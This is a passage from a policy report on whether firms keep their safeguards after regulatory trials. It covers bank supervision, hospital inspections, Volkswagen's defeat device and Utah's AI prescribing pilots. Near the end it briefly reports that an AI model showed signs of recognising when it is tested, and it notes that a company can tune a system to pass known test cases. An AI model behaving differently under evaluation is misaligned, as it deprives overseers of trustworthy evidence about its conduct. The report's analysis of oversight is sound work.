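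Comparisons over time also became harder in June 2025, when inspectors began ordering drivers off the road for failing an English test. The official guidance exempted the zones near the border. A later rise in the figures for Mexican long-haul drivers could reflect the new policy even if they drove as safely as before.

### Japan's shared scooters

Japan used to treat electric scooters as mopeds, so riders needed a driving licence and a helmet. From 2021, the government let a few rental companies, including Luup, the largest, operate under special terms in approved areas. Riders still needed a licence, but helmets became optional and the scooters were limited to 15 kilometres an hour.

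A new law replaced these terms on 1 July 2023. It created a class of small scooters that anyone aged 16 or over can ride without a licence at up to 20 kilometres an hour. Helmets are recommended but not compulsory. The change applied to the whole market, including private owners.

The companies' main safeguards during the trial were speed limiters, licence checks and limits on where people could ride. Luup also made customers pass a test on traffic rules. After the law changed, it kept the test and later began suspending riders who collected too many penalty points for traffic violations. It checked customers' ages instead of their licences because the law no longer required a licence, so it was not dropping a safeguard it was supposed to keep.

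Japan's National Police Agency recorded 41 injury accidents involving electric scooters in 2022, during the trials. The agency's figures for the new class of scooter are much higher.

| Period | Injury accidents | Traffic violations penalised by police |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2023 | 85 | 7,130 |
| January to December 2024 | 338 | 41,246 |

There were about eight times as many accidents in 2024 as in 2022, but Luup's network grew several times larger between those years. Measuring the change in risk would require figures for rides or distance travelled. The number of Luup parking spots is a poor substitute because customers use some spots much more than others. The 2022 figure also includes accidents involving privately owned scooters under the old rules.

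Between the second half of 2023 and 2024, the annual rate of scooter accidents doubled while the rate of violations nearly tripled, so penalties rose from about 84 per accident to 122. Riders may have become more careless, or police may have begun watching scooters more closely. The number of accidents that injure someone depends less on police effort, so it is probably the better guide to danger.

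Riders committed most of these violations, by going through red lights or riding where scooters are not allowed. Roughly one in six riders in accidents had been drinking, a far higher share than among cyclists. The new law changed who could ride and how fast, so the riders of 2024 were a different group from the licensed drivers of 2022. Rider behaviour could therefore get worse even if every company kept the same controls.

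The companies are still responsible for controls that affect riders. Luup can decide whether to rent scooters near bars late at night, how hard its test is, and how quickly to suspend someone who rides dangerously. Its rental records could show whether it has become stricter or more lenient since the trial. Comparing the number of riders it suspended per 100,000 rides with the number police penalised would help separate the company's conduct from its customers'.

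## What do studies of inspection and monitoring show about unwatched conduct?

Organisations usually behave better when closely watched, according to researchers who have measured conduct with and without observation. The difference ranges from a percent or two for air pollution near American monitors to as much as fortyfold for the exhaust of Volkswagen's diesel cars. None of this research covers regulatory sandboxes, but it measures the same conduct in both conditions, which the records of Upstart, MaNaDr and Cruise do not.

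### Two supervisors for almost 500 lenders

In 1983, hundreds of American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, suddenly lost most of their supervision. Thrifts took deposits and mostly made home loans. A federal board moved the office that supervised thrifts in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas from Little Rock to Dallas at a few months' notice. The relocation packages were meagre, and 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division quit. Only two of those who stayed were field supervisors, and they shared almost 500 thrifts. Later in the decade, a supervisor normally handled no more than three.

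*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) treats the move as a natural experiment. The board wanted an office with better transport links, so its decision had nothing to do with how the thrifts were run. The rules also stayed the same. Kandrac and Schlusche could therefore compare the district's 170 or so federally chartered thrifts with similar thrifts elsewhere, before and after the supervisors left.

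Over the whole period after the move, the share of thrifts' assets in risky property investments, such as construction loans, rose by an average of about 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the district than elsewhere. By the end of 1985 the gap had grown to more than 7 points. The district's thrifts also grew 15% to 21% faster. Congress had recently legalised most of these investments, so a thrift could become much riskier without breaking a rule.

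Their financial reports, however, would have led a regulator who relied on them to conclude that the thrifts were getting safer. The thrifts' reported capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, improved slightly compared with thrifts elsewhere. But the improvement came from accounting items such as goodwill and deferred losses, and without them the capital ratio fell by about one percentage point.

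In early 1986 the other districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks of intensive examinations, and the extra risk-taking stopped. The visiting staff did not know the individual thrifts, which suggests that attention alone can restrain a firm. But the risky loans were already on the books. Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the lapse in supervision caused about 24 additional failures, which cost $5.4 billion. This estimate is rougher than the others because it applies the link between risk and failure in other districts to this one.

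Two comparisons suggest that falling oil prices did not cause the extra risk-taking, although the district's economy depended on oil. Thrifts in Arkansas, which had little oil, also took more risk than thrifts in neighbouring Missouri, and commercial banks in the district, which had a different supervisor, showed no such change. The main weakness is that the evidence comes from a single episode, in an industry that had unusual room to take risks because it had just gained access to unfamiliar investments. Kandrac and Schlusche also acknowledge that earlier research found no link between the number of examiners and how lenient regulators were.

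### Better care while the visitors are there

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects them without warning every 18 to 36 months. A hospital that does badly can lose its accreditation. In *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) compared Medicare patients admitted during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before and the three weeks after, at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012.

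Among hospital patients admitted during inspections, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted at other times. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions. At major teaching hospitals, it was 0.38 points. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny*, an account from Harvard Medical School, that the effect faded soon after the inspectors left.

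Hospitals did not choose their inspection weeks, so a difference in patients is an unlikely explanation. But nobody knows what the staff did differently, and infection rates and other safety measures that inspectors care about did not clearly improve. The confidence interval for the overall effect runs from 0.01 to 0.22 points, so the true effect could be very close to zero.

Studies of individual clinicians measure conduct more directly, though it is hard to learn what a clinician does when no observer is present. Gokul explains in a World Bank blog post that researchers in the Arusha region of Tanzania interviewed patients soon after their visits to reconstruct what the clinician had done. They did this before and after an observer arrived at the clinic.

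Leonard and Masatu (2006), in *Outpatient process quality evaluation and the Hawthorne Effect*, report that the quality of doctors' care rose by 13 percentage points when observers arrived. It then fell steadily while the observers were still there, and was close to its old level by the tenth to fifteenth consultation. According to the Center for Global Development, a research institute, unobserved doctors did not change, so the rise was probably a response to being watched. However, the measure depends on patients' memories, and the observers were fellow doctors on a research team who could not fine anyone or take away a licence.

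Rowe (2014) describes a slightly larger difference in Kenya. Across 1,132 consultations, community health workers made treatment errors 16.4 percentage points less often when observed in a hospital than when unobserved in their villages. Hospitals and villages differ in other ways, so observation may account for only part of the gap.

### Pollution on unsampled days

Many American air monitors sample particle pollution only one day in six to save money. In the early 1990s, a site cost about $21,000 a year on this schedule and $41,000 if it sampled every day. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the sampling calendar before the year begins, so anyone can look up which days the monitors will sample.

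In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around monitors that sample one day in six on sampling days and on the other five days. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on sampling days. The difference was more than 7% when a county's recent readings were close to the legal limit, and almost zero when its air had recently been good. Zou found no such pattern around monitors that sampled daily, and it disappeared where a monitor had closed.

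Local governments seem to have played a part. They face penalties if a county exceeds the limit, and they were 10% more likely to issue public air-quality warnings on sampling days. The largest differences tended to be in places with many wood-product manufacturers, which often run below full capacity and can presumably cut production for a day at little cost.

The satellite passes once a day, at about 10:30 a.m., and measures the whole column of air above a square ten kilometres wide. Zou can therefore show that pollution fell on monitored days, but not which factories reduced it.

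### Cars that do well in the laboratory

Regulators use a laboratory test to check that European carmakers meet limits on carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions. Cars registered in 2001 emitted about 4% more on the road than the official figure, and by 2016 the gap had reached about 37%, according to *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* by Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) of the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation.

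Some gap between laboratory and road emissions is inevitable, because people drive faster than the laboratory test does, and in colder and more heavily loaded cars. *Towards zero CO2 emissions*, a study in the European Commission's research repository, used on-board data from 7.7 million cars and found that technical and behavioural factors both matter. But a fixed difference between laboratory and road conditions cannot explain why the gap grew ninefold under the same test. Carmakers probably improved their test results faster than they reduced fuel use on the road. ICCT (2024) calculated that official emissions of combustion and hybrid cars fell by 19.5% between 2009 and 2022, while their emissions on the road fell by 5.8%.

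A more realistic test, introduced from 2017, cut the gap to about 8% for cars registered in 2018. The gap has since slowly grown. For cars registered between 2021 and 2023, it was 11% to 12% according to drivers' own fuel records, but fuel meters built into the cars showed 18% in 2021 and 19% in 2023. The choice of data source therefore affects the figure more than the recent trend does.

A gap between test results and real-world results does not always mean bad conduct. In 2023, plug-in hybrids, which run on either a battery or an engine, emitted about five times their official value on the road. Díaz and colleagues attribute this mainly to the test, which greatly overestimates how much owners drive on battery power, so the cars may work exactly as designed.

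Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests of its diesel cars. Software in the cars detected when they were being tested and turned on the full pollution controls only during the test, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs. Volkswagen admitted installing the software in nearly half a million vehicles, according to a Congressional Research Service report (Yacobucci, 2015).

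Repeating the official test would not have exposed Volkswagen's software, because the cars passed every time. Regulators found it after researchers at West Virginia University measured exhaust in 2014 and raised questions about emissions on the road, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The case shows that a company can keep up this kind of deception across several model years. But a case that became famous because the company was caught cannot show how many others try.

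### Improvements that last

Some inspections have effects long after the inspectors leave. *Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks' commercial real estate risk* (Jo, Demartis and Palligkinis, 2026) examines two kinds of check on large euro-area banks. In 2021 and 2022, supervisors spent up to three months inspecting each of 22 banks on site and reviewed 15 others remotely.

The researchers measured how much money the banks had set aside for every euro of bad commercial property loans. This ratio rose after the on-site inspections and stayed higher for at least eight quarters. It also rose immediately after the desk reviews, but that increase disappeared after two quarters.

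Follow-up is one likely reason for the difference. An on-site inspection typically ended with a letter to the chief executive listing required actions and any deadlines. The banks may have been obeying orders to set more money aside, and Jo and colleagues accept that they cannot separate this from a real change in attitude. Supervisors also chose which banks to inspect according to risk, so the comparison is less reliable than the one between thrifts. All of these banks remained under supervision afterwards.

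Inspections can improve disclosure too. *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2020) examines unexpected inspections of Italian banks, which were chosen almost at random. Inspected banks became more likely to reclassify loans as bad. An inspection does not make borrowers less able to pay, so the banks had probably been understating their losses. The banks also changed their lending policies afterwards.

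Regulators may be able to change firms' conduct without visiting them. Brazil's central bank uses software to help supervise banks' lending. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik (2025), in *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision*, found that when the software led to supervisory action, banks revealed inconsistencies in the risks they had reported and lent less to weak borrowers.

Abbassi, Iyer and colleagues report in *Stressed Banks?* that banks reduced their riskier securities and their lending after the European Central Bank announced a large review of them. Once the review was over, the banks bought riskier securities again but did not return to riskier lending. One plausible reason is that a bank can replace a bond within days, whereas finding new borrowers takes much longer and their loans commit the bank for years.

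Evidence conflicts on whether improvements in health care last. In *Changing health care provider performance through measurement*, Leonard and Masatu (2017) repeatedly measured the work of 96 Tanzanian clinicians over ten weeks and encouraged them to follow medical protocols. Eighteen months later, quality was still 5 percentage points higher, without extra training, equipment or pay. But the researchers followed up only 45 of the 96, and if these were the most conscientious, the lasting effect is smaller than it looks.

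*What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes a study by Bradley Staats and colleagues that followed more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 American hospitals for over three years. Hand-washing compliance rose when the hospitals began monitoring each person electronically, then gradually declined while the monitoring continued. In the units that stopped monitoring, Staats reports, compliance fell below its original level.

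Hengchen Dai, one of Staats's co-authors, suggested in Becker's Hospital Review's *Monitoring hand hygiene may decrease compliance in the long run without follow-up* that monitoring had replaced the caregivers' own motivation, so neither remained when the monitoring stopped. Dai said the researchers had no data to test this. Whatever the cause, years of monitoring did not create a habit that lasted after it ended. The Tanzanian clinicians had regular contact with peers who reminded them what good care involved, and that may have mattered more than the measurement.

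Accreditation as a whole has a better record than the inspection week alone. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found 15 studies that reported better results for patients, five that reported no effect and none that reported an overall harmful effect. However, several of these studies compared high-compliance hospitals with low-compliance ones, and the high-compliance hospitals may have been better run to begin with.

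### Why the sizes differ so much

| Setting | Difference between watched and unwatched | Did people know when it counted? | How quickly could conduct change back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US air pollution | 1.6%; over 7% near the legal limit | Yes, from a published calendar | Within a day |
| US hospital deaths | 0.12 points, from a base of 7.21% | Only once inspectors arrived | Within days |
| Tanzanian consultations | 13 points at first | Yes, the observer was present | Within 10 to 15 patients |
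| US thrifts' risky property investments | Over 7 points after two years | They had two supervisors for almost 500 thrifts | Slowly, as loans built up |
| European cars' CO2 | 37% at the 2016 peak | Yes, a standard laboratory test | Design choices last for the life of the model |
| Volkswagen's nitrogen oxides | Up to 40 times the standard | Yes, the software detected the test | Instantly |

These figures are not on a common scale, and some of the small ones may reflect large changes in conduct. Suppose factories that can cut production at short notice emit 10% of a county's particles, and the rest comes from traffic, heating and dust. For total pollution to fall by 1.6%, those factories would have to cut their emissions by 16%. Deaths reflect conduct even less directly, because many patients would survive, or die, whatever the staff did that week.

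Even so, effects are larger and more temporary where people know exactly when they are being measured and can easily change their conduct. Volkswagen's software is the extreme case, because it detected the test automatically and could switch without effort. A wood-product factory has to know the monitoring schedule and give up a day's production. Where people have little to gain, they may not bother, which would explain why Zou found almost no difference in counties with clean air.

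Surprise inspections help reveal unwatched conduct, but less than one might expect. Hospital staff did not know when inspectors would come, but they could still become more careful once the inspectors arrived. The Italian inspections could reveal more because loan files let inspectors judge decisions that the bank made months earlier, when nobody was watching. MaNaDr's call logs would allow the same kind of review.

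Conduct is most likely to persist when changing it back takes effort. A bank that has rebuilt its loan book or adopted new procedures under a deadline would have to work to undo those changes. Equipment can have the same effect, since a speed limiter keeps working when nobody checks it. But software makes it easy to build equipment that works differently when it is being checked.

### From inspections to trials

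A regulator cannot apply the figures from this research to firms leaving a trial. But the studies support the deterrence model's prediction that firms are most likely to drop controls that are expensive and hard to see, and the thrifts' accounts show that reports can look better while risk grows. The studies also suggest checking for longer than a few months. The thrifts' extra risk took about two years to reach its full size, so a regulator who looked three months after the supervisors left would have missed most of it.

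Trials last longer than most inspections, which could make good conduct more durable. In six months a firm can write procedures, train staff and build automatic checks, while a hospital can do little more than pay closer attention during an inspection week. But the end of a trial is also more final. A hospital knows inspectors will return within three years, and a county knows the monitor will run again in six days, so both need to stay able to perform well. A firm that expects no further visits can dismiss the people who did the checking, and then it can't quickly return to its old standard.

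The Tanzanian clinicians seem to have grown used to the observer within a dozen or so patients. If the employees of a firm on trial do the same, their conduct in the fifth month may be close to normal, and may predict their later conduct better than the first week does. This is less likely to hold for the managers who decide how many advisers to employ, because they know that a decision on the licence is coming. In an advice firm, the way advisers talk to customers might therefore change less after the trial than the number of recommendations they check. Nobody has tested this, and employees may take longer to relax around a regulator than around a visiting researcher.

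A firm's legal position usually changes when it leaves a trial, and this is the largest difference from the thrifts' case. The thrifts had the same rules before and after they lost their supervisors, so Kandrac and Schlusche could isolate the effect of supervision. The thrifts also had no say in losing their supervisors, whereas firms apply to join a trial and regulators choose among them. Firms that complete a trial may therefore be more careful than the average thrift was, or better at impressing a regulator.

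## How far can trial evidence about AI deployers be trusted?

An AI deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system on real people or tasks, whether or not it built the system. A deployer's trial results are fairly good evidence of how the same version of the system will handle similar cases after the trial. They are much weaker evidence of whether staff will keep checking it, whether the company will report its mistakes, or how the service will cope with many more customers. Deployers also change their systems often, so even the good evidence can go out of date within months.

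### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs a regulatory sandbox that can suspend state rules for AI companies. Its first prescription pilot was with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. A patient pays $4 and chooses from about 190 medicines. The AI asks about side effects, other medicines and recent health changes, then either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

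The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although the title calls it a draft, both sides signed it in October 2025. The state's licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic over AI renewals as long as the company kept to the agreement. A second company, Legion, has similar terms for psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

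In autumn 2026 Nolla Health went further, with an AI that issues initial prescriptions for topical acne treatments. Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month. It excludes severe acne, and the pilot ends on 5 October 2027, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

| Pilot | Physician approves before sending | Physician reviews afterwards | Later checks |
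|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion | First 250 requests; must agree with the AI in over 98% | Next 1,000 requests; must agree in over 99% | Monthly random sample |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Daily, in a stage covering 500 patients | Weekly sample |

In earlier cases, the worry was that a firm would quietly drop a control after the trial. In Utah, the most important control, a physician's approval, is removed on a published schedule during the trial.

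Perrone reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that 11 members of the state's medical licensing board asked the state to stop the Doctronic pilot in March 2026. The board had learned of the pilot from the news. The state refused because a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). That was a good reason to let the first phase continue, but it does not apply to the third phase, in which the AI acts alone unless its own rules call for a physician.

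Suppose the AI wrongly approves one renewal in 100, and physicians catch nine out of ten of these mistakes. In the first phase, one patient in 1,000 gets an unsuitable renewal. Once physicians stop approving renewals in advance, the rate rises to one in 100, even though the AI has not changed. The number of patients harmed in the first phase is therefore a poor guide to the third phase, and how often physicians overruled the AI is a better one.

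Doctronic must file a final report covering harm, complaints and lawsuits within 30 days of the pilot's end. The agreement requires no reports after that, presumably because the temporary relief ends too. The AI cannot then move to an ordinary licence, since state and federal law reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. The Department of Commerce wants data from the pilots before it makes permanent changes to state law. Such a change could cover companies that never took part, so Utah may end up following its pilots with the step that relies most heavily on their results.

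### What Doctronic's results measure

Doctronic's first five months of results look good. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. Doctronic sent the rest to a second physician. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two agreed with the AI.

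The 97% figure is generous because it counts a recommendation as accepted if either physician accepted it. Out of 100 recommendations, the first physician accepted 91, and the second accepted about six of the remaining nine. No one reviewed the 91 again. If a second physician had rejected 5% of those, both physicians would have agreed with the AI in only about 86 cases. Even 97% falls short of the 98% threshold Utah set for Legion, although Legion's pilot covers fewer medicines and may measure agreement differently.

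The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If that information left out a worrying blood test, the physician may not have known about it and would then have agreed with the AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found nothing in the public materials to show that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes.

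Utah has since asked ten volunteer clinicians to check the results. They flagged safety concerns in 13 renewals where both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI, according to data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published. The AI had completed fewer than 600 renewals by the end of September, so the 13 make up more than 2%. If the volunteers have checked only some of those renewals, the true share is probably higher.

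Doctronic says there have been no adverse events. That could be true despite the flags, because a patient can take an unsuitable medicine for months without obvious harm. But the flags show how much a trial result can depend on who does the reviewing.

Those 600 renewals were about a quarter of the 2,317 requests. That is hard to reconcile with a 72% approval rate unless many people dropped out, or failed the identity or prescription checks, before the AI reached a decision. If so, the published agreement rates cover only the patients who reached an AI decision, and they may have had simpler cases or better paperwork than the people a larger service would attract.

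Utah has been fairly open about the limits of its evidence. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but no robust evidence yet that the service benefited patients. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities, though the office considered harm to typical users unlikely.

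Published accounts also disagree about the second phase. The signed agreement requires physicians to review all renewals for the next 1,000 patients after the fact, whereas Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases. If that means 100 cases out of 1,000, finding no serious errors would be compatible with a serious error rate as high as 3%, rather than 0.3% with full review. The agreement allows amendments, so both accounts may have been accurate when written.

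### What 500 clean cases can show

Suppose physicians review 500 of Nolla's prescriptions and find no serious error. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as 3/500, or 0.6%. A service that issued 100,000 prescriptions a year could make 600 serious errors in that year without contradicting its trial results.

That may be acceptable for acne creams, since a bad choice usually means irritated skin or wasted time, but it would be alarming for blood thinners, which are on Doctronic's list. To bring the upper bound down to one in 10,000, physicians would have to review 30,000 prescriptions without finding a serious error.

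Even the 0.6% bound holds only if three things stay the same, one of which is the model. If Nolla updated it after the 300th prescription, the current version would have only 200 clean cases, and the bound would be 1.5%. If Nolla released a new version every 50 prescriptions, the bound would be 6%. Pooling the versions is reasonable only if someone shows that the changes between them were trivial.

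Trial evidence also holds only if the patients stay similar. Nolla treats adults without severe acne, and 500 good results with them would not be evidence about teenagers or oral medicines. Patients can change even while the product stays the same. Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs the licensing board, told the Associated Press that a patient's medical history or situation has often changed after six months.

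The bound also depends on the reviewers. If they miss half of the serious errors, it doubles to 1.2%. A physician who has just approved 400 prescriptions may look less carefully at the next one, and the people who check the weekly sample may be less experienced than those who checked the first 100. One way to estimate how many errors reviewers miss would be to slip in a few prescriptions with known errors and count how many they catch.

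### Europe's exit reports

The European Union gives trial results a smaller role. Its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox by 2 August 2026. A sandbox's exit report creates no presumption that the product is lawful, so a company with a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, must still go through the same conformity assessment as its competitors.

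Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) write in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* that the report can also serve as evidence in later audits. They divide the process into 29 activities, and the last phase is monitoring after the company leaves. They call their reading of the law provisional because the EU had not yet issued official technical guidelines.

It seems right to treat the report as one piece of evidence among several, because it can go out of date quickly. To tell whether it still describes the product on sale, an auditor who reads it two years later needs to know which version of the system the company tested, on what kinds of people, and who judged the results.

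### What AI adds to the problem

AI makes it unusually easy for a firm to change its product after a trial. Upstart released a major version of its lending model about every eight months. A company built around a chatbot can change the chatbot's behavior in an afternoon by rewriting its instructions.

Doctronic's agreement anticipates such changes. It describes regular updates to safety parameters and "feedback loops" that bring clinical outcomes into the AI's training, but it does not expressly require the company to tell the state before it changes the model.

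One likely change would make the AI less cautious. The AI declined to renew a prescription in 28% of cases, and physicians thought 31% of those refusals were overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. This could move almost nine requests in 100 from a physician to the AI. If the AI were wrong in 1% of the 72 requests it already approves and 5% of the nine harder ones, its overall error rate would rise from 1% to about 1.4%. The agreement rates from the first five months would not have predicted that increase.

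Many deployers rent their model from a supplier, and when the supplier replaces or adjusts it, the product changes even if the deployer does nothing. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, warned that once an organisation has accepted an AI tool, the vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than the tool faced at first.

Some models also show signs of recognising when they are being tested. OpenAI's November 2026 system card reported such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra. This is a bigger problem for scripted tests than for live trials, where patients' requests look much the same before and after the firm leaves the trial.

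AI makes some checks easier, though. Doctronic promised to log every decision point, so an inspector could review renewals from months when nobody was checking. A regulator could also store the cases from the trial and run each new version of the system on them within hours. It would need to keep some cases secret and add new ones regularly, because a company that knows the test cases can tune its system to pass them.

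### Which findings carry over best

Trial evidence deserves the most trust when it is about how a fixed version of an AI system performs on similar cases, because that performance depends least on anyone's incentives. It can still change as customers change. Relman Colfax tested two fixed lending models and found that the gap in accuracy between them almost disappeared on later loans. Energy-saving programmes also did worse at later sites than at their first ones.

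Controls built into the software come next. Ontario's inspectors found no breaches of a purchase cap that a trading platform's software can enforce automatically. Doctronic's block on controlled drugs is a similar control, and an inspector can test it by requesting a controlled drug. But the company could change the setting. Doctronic left out injectable drugs for safety, but its other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, hopes to add some once the system has proved safe. In the extreme case, software can detect a test and behave differently during it, as Volkswagen's did.

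Controls that depend on staff are less likely to last. The Ontario platforms did badly at setting loss limits to suit each client, which takes judgement and time. American thrifts took more risk once almost all their supervisors had left.

Prescribing has the same weakness. If a physician costs $150 an hour and spends five minutes on a review, each review costs $12.50, about three times what Doctronic charges for a renewal. The company can afford that during a small trial that attracts investors and publicity. It cannot keep reviewing everything at that cost, so the care taken over the first 250 patients doesn't show how much care the 10,000th will get.

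Disclosure is even less reliable. A lapse in staff checks usually leaves traces that an inspector can find, such as MaNaDr's call logs, but a regulator who reads only the company's reports may not notice what they leave out. Cruise staff knew about the dragging and did not mention it to officials, even though California was watching the company closely. Good disclosure during a trial also depends partly on duties that end when the trial does, like Doctronic's monthly reports. It is more likely to last after the trial if the duty continues and outsiders hold some of the same data, as they do for Waymo's crashes.

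Trial evidence is least trustworthy about conduct at a much larger scale, because the trial contains no examples of it. MaNaDr's clinic held more very short consultations in one month than all 11 companies had held in Singapore's whole trial, and Waymo's trouble in the San Francisco power cut came from the size of its fleet. An AI prescriber might have a similar problem if a faulty update sent the same wrong answer to thousands of patients overnight.

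### Conditions after exit and what they cost

A regulator can make up for some of these weaknesses by attaching conditions to any permission that follows the trial. The cheapest condition is probably to require the same measurements after the trial as during it. Doctronic already counts renewals, refusals and disagreements with physicians every month, so continuing would cost little and give outsiders the before-and-after comparison that most of the earlier cases lack. Companies worried that competitors will learn from the figures could send the details to the regulator and publish only the totals.

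Notifying the regulator of changes is more burdensome if the company has to wait for an answer. Upstart left its programme rather than keep waiting for a review of its new variables. A lighter rule would let companies make minor changes at once and report them afterwards. For a major change, the company would first test the new version on stored cases, then release it to a small share of customers. The regulator would need staff who can tell a minor change from a major one. The deployer would need a contract requiring its supplier to announce updates, which a small company may struggle to get.

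Unannounced sampling addresses the problem of companies choosing what to show. Utah says it audits its pilots, but its audits rely on the reporting built into each agreement, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*. The state would do better to pick cases from the logs itself, without warning. The cost depends heavily on whether the rule requires a share of cases or a fixed number. The table again uses $12.50 per review, with a sample of 430 cases, which is enough to detect a rise in errors from 5% to 10%.

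| Renewals a month | Cost of reviewing 5% | Per renewal | Cost of reviewing 430 | Per renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $625 | $0.63 | $5,375 | $5.38 |
| 10,000 | $6,250 | $0.63 | $5,375 | $0.54 |
| 100,000 | $62,500 | $0.63 | $5,375 | $0.05 |

A small company that charges $4 couldn't afford a fixed sample, while a percentage would make a large company pay for far more reviews than the comparison needs. A sensible rule would require small companies to complete 430 reviews over several months and large ones to complete 430 every month. Neither sample would find rare, serious errors, so regulators would still need reports of harmed patients.

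Besides sampling, outside monitors can recommend changes. Relman persuaded Upstart to adopt nearly all of its recommendations, though it had no power to delay an update. But monitors are expensive, and a company that chooses and pays its own may choose a lenient one. Stevens reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026) that Utah announced outside evaluators along with its new health pilots in October 2026.

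Staged growth is the only one of these conditions that directly addresses scale. A prescriber that starts at 1,000 renewals a month and may double every quarter could reach 16,000 after a year, with a check on errors, complaints and staffing at each step. In the meantime, the company loses revenue and some patients who would have benefited have to wait. The steps are most useful when each one tests something that could fail as volume grows, such as how quickly a pharmacist can reach a physician.

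Finally, a regulator could send a company back to trial terms if its results get bad enough. Utah can already remove a company from its programme at once, but regulators whose only powers are drastic may hesitate to use them. With a numerical trigger, the regulator decides in advance when to act. Suppose reviewers normally disagree with the AI in 5% of cases, and an outsider samples 430 cases a month. If 35 or more disagreements in a month bring back advance approval by a physician, a company whose disagreement rate has doubled would set off the trigger in the first month about nine times out of ten. An unchanged company would set it off by chance in fewer than one year in 20.

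The trigger needs to be based on cases that the company did not choose, because otherwise it gives the company a strong reason to record fewer disagreements. Returning to advance approval would also be expensive for a large service, which would have to find physicians at short notice or turn patients away. A regulator could require advance approval again only for the group of medicines where the problem arose.

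### Would heavy conditions drive firms away?

If a trial demands too much, companies may not join it, and the regulator will learn nothing. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* predicts this problem in Europe, because companies may worry about confidentiality and would get neither relaxed rules nor a presumption of conformity for joining. They can demonstrate compliance through technical standards instead, or look for the least demanding national sandbox. Buscemi and colleagues think the law does allow some temporary relief, for instance from record-keeping duties, so how much a company would gain is not settled.

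The objection is strongest when a company can do business legally without the trial, as Upstart could and Waymo could not. Doctronic can end its agreement at any time, but it would then lose the state's protection for the activity it joined the trial to carry out. A regulator can therefore ask for quite a lot when the activity would otherwise be illegal, but if the activity is legal without the trial, either the conditions have to be light or lawmakers have to impose them on every company.

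Utah's experience fits this so far. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed new conditions for Doctronic midway through its trial. They included removing a heart rhythm drug from the trial's drug list, asking patients about bleeding before renewing blood thinners, and deleting a clause that said the company could not be liable for malpractice. Doctronic stayed in the trial, and by November it was planning to expand to other states. In October, Utah added Nolla and two more health companies. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows how many companies looked at the terms and decided not to apply.

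Not every proposed condition took effect quickly. In an article published at the end of August, the *JAMA Internal Medicine* researchers still described Doctronic's terms of service as capping damages and denying any doctor–patient relationship, according to Nonalgorithmic. They may have written it before Doctronic changed the terms, but a condition can't drive a firm away or protect anyone until the regulator enforces it.

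A condition can burden patients as well as the company. The memo discusses requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record, or give the patient a free video appointment, before the AI could renew a prescription. The office rejected this as a barrier to care, citing an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. That figure overstates the problem, because those adults could have taken the free appointment. But the requirement would have burdened Doctronic, which normally charges $39 for a video visit, nearly ten times the price of a renewal.

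The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records and note why any decline. It argued that a strict rule would add little safety because the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory tests. But in the same memo, it proposed requiring recent test results for several drugs on the list, including blood thinners and a common blood pressure pill. This weakens its argument for a light rule. Its specific proposals are still better than either general rule, because they require test results only for the few drugs where a missing test could be dangerous and let patients renew something like an allergy pill without one.
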